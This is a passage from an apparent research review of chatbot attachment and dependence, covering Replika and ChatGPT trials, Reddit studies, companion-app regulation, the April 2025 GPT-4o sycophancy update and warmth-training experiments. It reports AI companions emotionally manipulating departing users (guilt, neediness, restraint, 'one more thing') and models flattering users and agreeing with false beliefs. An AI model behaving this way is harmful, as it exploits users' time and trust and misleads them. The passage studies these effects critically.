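Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly during the MIT trial. Holidays could explain both changes, and the trial had no group without a chatbot to compare against. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included such a group by randomly assigning 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle.

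Among the 155 people who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it rules out large effects but not small ones. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group did, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

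Four weeks later, 22 per cent of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game players. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot was not more habit-forming than the games. That is fair, but Wordle is a demanding comparison because it has a huge following and offers a new puzzle every day. The participants also had not sought out a companion, unlike most people who download Replika.

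The three-factor theory predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more, but in the trial, loneliness on the first day was unrelated to how human Replika later seemed (ρ = 0.03). Wanting company at that moment predicted this much better (ρ = 0.40). People who anthropomorphised Replika more also thought it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano therefore propose that wanting company affects people's social lives by making the chatbot seem more human. However, they did not manipulate how human it seemed, and people who anthropomorphised it more did not differ on the separate measure of social health.

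A second study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, used general assistants instead of a companion app. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would.

Ratings of attachment rose by an average of 61 per cent in the first group and 28 per cent in the second. The difference was 33 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 64. A move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a rise of 100 per cent, so these percentages can make small changes look large. The comparison is also uneven because the first group rated the assistant they had been using, while the second rated AI in general.

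Dependence, which here included withdrawal and loss of control, did not rise more in the first group than in the second (a difference of −0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from −12 to 10). If people did become more attached, their dependence does not seem to have increased much. Some may not have meant affection by "attached", since 21 of the 45 people in the first group whose attachment rating rose denied having developed an emotional attachment.

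### Assistants as confidants

By the end, Chandra and colleagues' first group felt more comfortable than the second about taking personal struggles, stress and health worries to an AI, but no more comfortable about seeking companionship from one. This suggests they had come to treat the assistant more as a confidant than a friend, though for some the two overlapped. One participant wrote that ChatGPT knew things about them that even close friends did not, and that they had cried when saying goodbye to it.

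Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, found similar overlaps among people who had chosen their own chatbot. They surveyed 204 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 of them. Some people confided in ChatGPT about their feelings, while others used Replika for help with writing. Most ChatGPT users still saw it mainly as an assistant. They ranked adviser near the top of 16 possible roles for it, well above therapist and friend.

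Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (6.62 versus 2.44 out of 10) and attributed much more of a mind to it, but the two groups trusted their chatbot's performance almost equally. This comparison cannot establish what causes trust, because the groups are different people who chose different products. The result is consistent with Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people take advice from an AI they consider intelligent, whether or not they think it has feelings.

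Manoli and colleagues also describe interviews with users who formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. This suggests that people may not need to see a mind in a chatbot to grow attached to it.

### Dependence without affection

A finding from the MIT trial suggests that people can become dependent on a chatbot without confiding in it. Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics such as budgeting were more dependent than those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues had expected personal conversations to resemble companion app use, so one might have predicted more dependence from them.

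Each standard deviation of extra daily use went with a further 0.05 points of dependence in the non-personal group (*p* = .006), but if the analysis did count each person five times, the correct *p*-value is about 0.2, which is not significant. According to the summary OpenAI wrote with MIT, non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially with heavy use. But on average the non-personal group differed from the open-topic group by only 0.02 points, which was not significant even before any correction.

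Participants could also change the subject and use their accounts outside the daily task, so the heaviest users in the non-personal group may have spent much of their time on other topics. And because they chose how long to talk, they may have differed from heavy users in the other groups in ways unrelated to the assigned topic.

Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving instead of emotional support, and may lose confidence in their own judgement. This explanation is still worth testing. The dependence questionnaire could unintentionally capture this kind of reliance, because a programmer who cannot work without ChatGPT might agree that they always need it to be available, even if they feel no affection for it.

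Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked young people what dependence means to them. They surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 described themselves as dependent, and only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship.

Participants described turning to the chatbot first for nearly everything to save time, and handing over thinking they would once have done themselves. One could not start a project without brainstorming with AI, and another felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest. Their sessions were not significantly longer, so a measure based on long conversations could miss them.

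The standard questionnaires also largely missed people who called themselves dependent. Milton and colleagues used items from the same two scales as the MIT trial, and these people mostly disagreed with the items. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's. The researchers conclude that existing measures do not match how young people experience dependence. Another reading is that the emotional scale is accurate and these people are not emotionally dependent. Either way, a low score on it does not show that someone could easily manage without a chatbot.

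The two kinds of dependence can occur together. Some participants vented to a chatbot or asked it to help them sort through their feelings, and one called this an unhealthy habit. Participants who felt dependent were also more likely to say they used a chatbot more because it validated their thoughts and feelings. But someone can rely on ChatGPT to write every email without feeling affection for it or believing it has a mind. If this habit harms them, making the chatbot less humanlike may do little to help, because they use it to save effort.

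Handing a task to AI is not harmful in itself, and many participants were pleased with the time they saved. But one student reported learning less since handing schoolwork to AI, despite getting better grades. A programmer who had moved from writing code to reviewing the AI's code felt their skills starting to atrophy. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, so these accounts cannot show how much skill people had lost.

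## Companion apps: caring for the chatbot and trouble leaving it

Users of companion apps sometimes come to believe that the program needs something from them, such as company or reassurance, and acting on that belief may cost them time or peace of mind. Most of the evidence for this comes from users' own accounts. Companion apps can also make it harder for users to end a conversation, an effect that experiments have measured.

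### Feeling responsible for Replika

For *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched the Replika users' forum on Reddit for posts containing words related to mental health. They analysed 582 relevant posts from 500 accounts, written between 2017 and 2021. Luka, Replika's maker, advertised it at the time as a friend that "genuinely cares about you".

Replika's messages also described needs of its own, along with stories of illness and family trouble, claims to be "real" and "alive", and complaints of loneliness while the user was away. Some users responded much as they would to a person. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her waiting by her phone. Another told Replika they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". They deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. A third felt extreme guilt for having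 "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative around it, but could not delete it because it was their best friend.

Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, which means considering a partner's perspective and needs when deciding what to do. They argue that it distinguishes emotional dependence on Replika from dependence on other technology, since few people worry that a social network will be lonely without them. Some users seemed to put Replika's supposed needs above their own distress. They kept using it when its messages became demanding or abusive, and one user who was about to self-harm kept turning to it for help even though its replies were making things worse.

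The feelings that users attributed to Replika in these posts gave them a reason to stay, although attributing feelings to an AI did not make people follow it more in the experiments on factual advice. Users could have this reason to stay without being sure that Replika was conscious. One user wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other, much like the users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed.

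The posts cannot show how common these experiences are. Harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and good ones in 144, but the researchers had searched for words such as "depressed", "suicide" and "panic attack", which contented users have less reason to write. Most posts also describe a single moment, so they don't show whether caring for Replika made anyone's mental health worse. Users who struggled with loneliness generally wrote that they had been lonely before they downloaded the app. Replika has also changed since 2021, when it combined an early language model with scripted dialogue.

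### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A user who types "I'm going to head off now" has stated a goal of leaving, and researchers can time how long they take to do it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two newer collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

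They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a prepared goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.AI and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

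Only the apps' replies were real in what the paper's abstract calls "1,200 real farewells". The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the possessive replies may have come from characters written to be possessive. The researchers do not know whether the companies intended the replies or whether they emerged from training.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Everyone then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows the results alongside how often each tactic appeared in the audit.

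| Type of reply | What Jessie's reply did | Share of manipulative replies in audit | Average time spent after goodbye | Further messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wished the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Premature exit | Objected that the user was leaving already | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Begged the user to stay because it needed them | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
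| Pressure to respond | Complained of not getting an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Announced that it had one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Described grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used several tactics.

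All five tactics the researchers tested kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The abstract reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×", but that ratio is so large because people in the neutral group wrote almost nothing. At least three in four of them sent no further message. The most effective tactic kept people about 82 seconds longer, and the plea of neediness about 26. These delays are short, though a daily user could encounter such replies many times.

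Whether the extra time was a loss depends on what people wanted. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written at least once more, and in 75.4 per cent of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. These people took longer to reach a goal they had restated in their own words, but the experiment had given them that goal by requiring a goodbye. Everyone in this sample who had received the "one more thing" reply showed curiosity about it, so some may have changed their minds. They did not seem to gain much by staying, since enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer.

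The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might also have delayed people, without any manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's reply to a goodbye affects when people leave, but not how much of the delay comes from emotional pressure.

### Guilt, politeness and curiosity

The experiment gives little evidence that people stayed because they cared about Jessie. Guilt ratings did not explain the effect of any tactic. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages, many of them objections, and curiosity helped explain the success of "one more thing".

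Of the people who replied to Jessie's pleas to stay, 54 per cent were polite, and one assured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". The polite participants may have been following social habits without thinking, as the participants in Nass's experiments did.

Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, whereas some Replika users had known their companion for months or years. The experiment therefore did not test the kind of care Laestadius and colleagues describe. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. This tactic evidently works without attachment, but a ten-minute difference is too short to show whether a long relationship would make a needy plea more effective.

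*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that people have one psychological system for seeking comfort and another for giving it. On this account, an attached user who leaves a distressed companion gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help. De Freitas calls the appeal to the second motive "caregiving-system capture" and derives two predictions that still need testing. Experimentally increasing attachment should make pleas of distress more effective at keeping users from leaving, and feeling responsible for the chatbot should help explain why some users see less of other people.

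Commercial incentives may discourage the neediest replies. When 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app, the needy reply raised their stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 out of 100, and the arm-grabbing reply raised it to 74. The "one more thing" reply did not raise it, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. That reply also held people longest in the experiment, so a company that wanted to keep users talking would have most reason to use it.

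An app can also discourage people from deleting their accounts. Shen and colleagues quote a 2025 message in which Character.AI warned people who were doing so that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared".

### Grief after a companion changes

Some users want to keep a companion but lose it because the company changes the software. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, scripted messages in a corporate tone interrupted users who tried to continue the role-play. Users called their companions "lobotomized". Users had already used that word in posts collected by Laestadius and colleagues, after Luka moved free features into a paid subscription in late 2020.

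*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Harvard-led study of 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT. De Freitas and other researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent after Replika's update, and from 20 to 33 per cent after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent on Replika and 15 per cent on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

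The sudden rise makes it very likely that the updates caused the reaction on the forums. It does not show that the average user became more distressed, since upset people have more reason to post and the researchers classified words without assessing anyone clinically. Some of the anger may also have been subscribers' ordinary annoyance at losing a feature.

The same research project tried to distinguish annoyance from grief. Replika users rated how disappointed they would be to lose their companion and other things they liked, and how much they would mourn each. They did not expect losing the companion to disappoint them much more than losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a pet more than the companion. These are predictions by people who still used the app, but they are better evidence of distress at separation than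 complaints about an update.

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four functions of an attachment bond, which conflicts with Impram and colleagues' more cautious review. They disagree mainly about whether companions act as a secure base, giving users the security to pursue other goals. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this function is the most tentative. Studies have found that some users feel more connected to other people, but have rarely found that the companion gave them this security.

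### Neglected responsibilities and relational risks

A companion app could harm users' goals more seriously by displacing work, school or sleep. Shen and colleagues list conflict with other activities among the symptoms Reddit users reported. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide alleges that he withdrew from offline activities as he became attached to one of the app's characters.

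Such accounts deserve attention, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics see too little evidence of impaired functioning to call it an addiction. Someone who writes that a chatbot ruined their grades may be right, or may have turned to the chatbot because school was already going badly. Finding out which came first would require records of grades, attendance or sleep from before and after the person started using the app.

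Conversation logs avoid some of the problems of relying on users' memories. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. They excluded transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a user voicing a fictional character may not be expressing their own feelings. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours related to "emotional overreliance", such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring important judgements to the chatbot, and categorises harm visible in the conversation separately.

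At least one sign of emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the 114 conversations, but in only 9.8 per cent of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5 per cent of conversations, so most conversations with these signs contained no visible harm. "Overreliance" here means support-seeking that becomes compulsive, exclusive or a threat to the user's autonomy. The word has a different meaning in studies of AI advice, and in this study nobody checked whether the chatbot's answers were wrong.

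These percentages are not estimates for all users. Of the 303 people surveyed, 167 agreed to share their data, and those with the most troubling conversations may have been less willing to do so. Harms such as a missed deadline also appear in a transcript only if the user mentions them. The taxonomy is useful mainly because it separates dependence from harm, so later studies can measure whether one leads to the other.

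### Who seems most prone

Attachment anxiety is a persistent fear of being rejected or abandoned by other people. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang surveyed 504 Chinese chatbot users, whose average age was about 23, in spring 2024. Users with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, such as failing to cut down (*r* = 0.48), and a stronger emotional attachment to the chatbot (*r* = 0.50).

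Anxiety was linked to problematic use mainly among people inclined to anthropomorphise AI, such as those who agreed that it is alive. Among those who were not, the direct relationship was close to zero. This fits the idea that a chatbot can reassure someone who fears rejection only if they see it as able to accept them.

The survey cannot establish that explanation. Participants answered questions about themselves only once, so heavy use could have increased their attachment or their tendency to see AI as alive. Emotional attachment and problematic use were also so closely correlated (*r* = 0.80) that the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing. The average score for problematic use was only 2.1 out of 5. Attachment anxiety is therefore a plausible risk factor, but a poor basis for predicting that a particular anxious person will have trouble.

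People with few close contacts may be another such group. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, although network size, age, gender and other background factors together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. More intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, but people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves.

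This result suggests that why people use a chatbot matters more than how much they use it. Unhappy people may seek out companion chatbots, so the result does not show that companionship use lowers wellbeing. While 12 per cent named companionship as their main purpose, 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", so the measured share of companionship users depends on how researchers ask.

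### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps can also help with a goal many users have, which is to feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion or another person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. According to De Freitas's summary, the AI relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger and better than YouTube. Over a week of daily use, people felt better after each conversation, but the benefit did not grow from day to day.

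Longer comparisons are less favourable. De Freitas describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had briefly met face to face. Guingrich and Graziano detected no effect on loneliness after three weeks of using Replika. An AI companion can relieve loneliness briefly without producing a lasting improvement.

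Favourable accounts have the same sampling problem as accounts of harm. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed popular posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members, where people described less loneliness and better mental health. Many had started using a chatbot for other things, not to find a companion. People who regretted such a relationship would have less reason to join the community or stay in it. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes research that found signs of both effects. Forum posts can show that a benefit or a harm is possible, but not which is more common.

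### Laws and reminders

California and China now regulate companion chatbots directly. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Companies must also have a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use that it is not human and that they should take a break.

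China's rules cover more of the relationship between user and chatbot. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. Five state agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual relatives or partners to minors. They also set requirements for copying data, giving notice before a service ends, handling appeals and intervening when a user seems at risk.

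The change shows one difficulty in protecting people who are already attached. Several large Chinese companies restricted or withdrew the companions that users had created, while others adjusted theirs and kept them running. Yuan and colleagues studied 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Users saved their chat histories and tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, but one wrote that the rebuilt companion felt like someone different. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the law forced any particular company to withdraw its companions, because the law did not specify what form any withdrawal should take.

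Companies could make such losses less abrupt. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for relationships with its companions, and proposes endings that help users apply what they have learned to human relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint as a possible cause of harm, along with a companion's tendency to make users feel protective of it. Both papers offer proposals or hypotheses for others to test.

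Direct evidence that reminders or break prompts reduce dependence is hard to find. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that in November a Carnegie Mellon University team was still looking for the right moment to intervene. The measures it might develop included alerts about unhealthy conversations.

Related findings give some reason to doubt that such reminders work. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner stating that a chatbot was not human had no detectable effect, though participants had only one conversation and were not using a companion app. Some Replika users also knew that they were talking to software and felt love or guilt anyway. Timing may be a problem too. In Milton and colleagues' survey, feeling dependent was associated with frequent sessions rather than long ones, and someone who opens an app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time might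 never see a three-hour reminder.

Restrictions on manipulative goodbyes have better support, because De Freitas and colleagues showed in a randomised experiment that such goodbyes delay people who are leaving. Flourish's results suggest that a companion app can do without these goodbyes. Researchers could run a similar experiment on break prompts by showing them to a random half of an app's regular users. They could measure how soon those users stop, how often they return that day, and whether they sleep more or finish more of what they had planned.

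## GPT-4o and the cost of a warm manner

GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, attracted the kind of loyalty users show to companion apps. OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. The company later withdrew one version for flattering users, removed the model altogether, brought it back after complaints, and retired it in February 2026. These events suggest that some users became attached to GPT-4o's manner, but they can't show what caused the attachment because there was no comparison group.

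The case also raises the possibility that training a chatbot to sound warm makes its answers less accurate. The four-link chain leaves out this effect, which would harm users even if they trusted the chatbot no more than before.

### An early warning about voice

GPT-4o could reply to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person does. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, a safety report from August 2024, discussed anthropomorphism and emotional reliance as possible effects on society. OpenAI reasoned that a humanlike voice might lead people to trust the model's false statements more. It also thought users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but might harm healthy relationships. Some early testers had already used language that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together."

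A tester might say that as a joke, and OpenAI described such cases as seemingly benign. The company had not studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its project with MIT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In that project's trial, voice did not make people more dependent than text did. OpenAI was forced to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because of the content of its responses.

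### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

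The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI believes something similar happened in April, when several changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

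The company's usual tests did not reveal the problem. The model did well on them, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. It later started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when user data look good.

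OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the user ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed to the flattery. The ratings are therefore only a plausible cause.

### Removal, return and retirement

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. It brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers regained access, and that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

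Attachment was probably not the only reason for the complaints. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A novelist who has spent months learning what to ask one model has good reason to object to losing it, even without an emotional bond.

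OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If only subscribers could choose it, this figure understates its popularity among people who had the option. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1 per cent is also 100,000 people. Shortly before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

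### How OpenAI counts emotional reliance

Four months before GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 per cent of messages, showed unusual attachment to ChatGPT. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users that year at 700 million, and 0.15 per cent of them would be about a million people.

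OpenAI looked for these users with a detailed guide to the signs of emotional reliance. The guide distinguishes healthy use from possible signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But OpenAI counted signs that appeared in conversations, and did not ask these users whether they had neglected any of these.

Signs this rare are hard to count. If 0.1 per cent of users were attached in this way, and the detection system caught 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 0.15 per cent of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Users who are attached but never mention it would not be counted.

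The company also retrained GPT-5 to respond differently to these users. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. In OpenAI's example, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The chatbot thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

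| Test of emotional reliance | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | About 80% fewer undesired replies than GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Difficult test conversations, graded automatically | 97% of replies as desired, up from 50% for the earlier GPT-5 |
| Difficult test conversations, graded by clinicians | 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |

The automatic grades and the clinicians' grades are hard to compare, because each measures the updated GPT-5 against a different older model. The clinicians, who also graded conversations about suicide and other mental health problems, agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the desired reply was often a matter of judgement. All three results concern the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI has not reported whether users became less dependent afterwards or saw more of their friends.

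### Training models to be warm

OpenAI's experience in April involved several changes at once, so it can't show what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated the effect of warmth better in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and factual accuracy of every reply unchanged. The new replies contained more empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and validation of the user.

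The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained the finished models further on these new examples. The models were GPT-4o and four open models of various sizes from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. After two training passes through the examples, the researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers: 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories.

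The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model called coughing to stop a heart attack an interesting response, while most models will confirm that it is a hoax.

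The researchers also added sentences to the questions in which the user expressed a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

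In one illustration, a user who has been feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

The paper's abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 points higher, but none of these averages is above 12.1, so the upper part of that range must come from particular models and conditions. Sycophancy accounts for less of the increase than the flat-Earth example suggests. Warm models' error rates were about seven points higher even when the user expressed no belief, so only about four of the 11 extra points reflect a greater tendency to agree with mistakes.

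Warm training reduced accuracy most when a message expressed sadness. This result is the most relevant to attachment, because people who use a chatbot as a confidant are more likely to tell it that they are sad. But the researchers wrote the sad sentences themselves, and they point out that real messages may rarely combine a sad disclosure with a factual question.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain the warm models'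 mistakes.

Lost knowledge doesn't seem to explain the extra errors either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. A company that ran only the standard tests could easily miss the rise in errors.

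The rewriting leaves more room for doubt, because the researchers checked a random sample of only 50 rewritten messages. If GPT-4o dropped caveats or corrections to make replies sound kinder, the models may have learned to do the same. The cold versions do not rule this out, because there is less reason to soften a correction when making a reply colder. The warm style also included validating the user, and teaching a model to validate people could plausibly teach it to agree with them. The experiment is good evidence that this way of adding warmth causes errors, but weaker evidence about a warm style that leaves out validation.

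When Ibrahim and colleagues told three original models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how a developer adds warmth. OpenAI may use more sophisticated methods than the study did, so the study's figures can't be used to estimate how much less accurate GPT-4o's warm manner made its answers.

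The study also had no human users, but the formula for overreliance gives a rough estimate of how such errors could affect them. The person in the earlier example accepted 95 per cent of the AI's right answers and 75 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, the person's score falls by 0.70 points for each percentage point of accuracy the AI loses. If a chatbot became 7.4 points less accurate, their score would fall by about 5.2 points, even if they trusted it as much as before. If they accepted only 30 per cent of its wrong answers, their score would fall by about 1.9 points.

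### Flattering advice about conflicts

Many people ask chatbots for advice that nobody can mark as right or wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how flattery affects people who ask about conflicts with others. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

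The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

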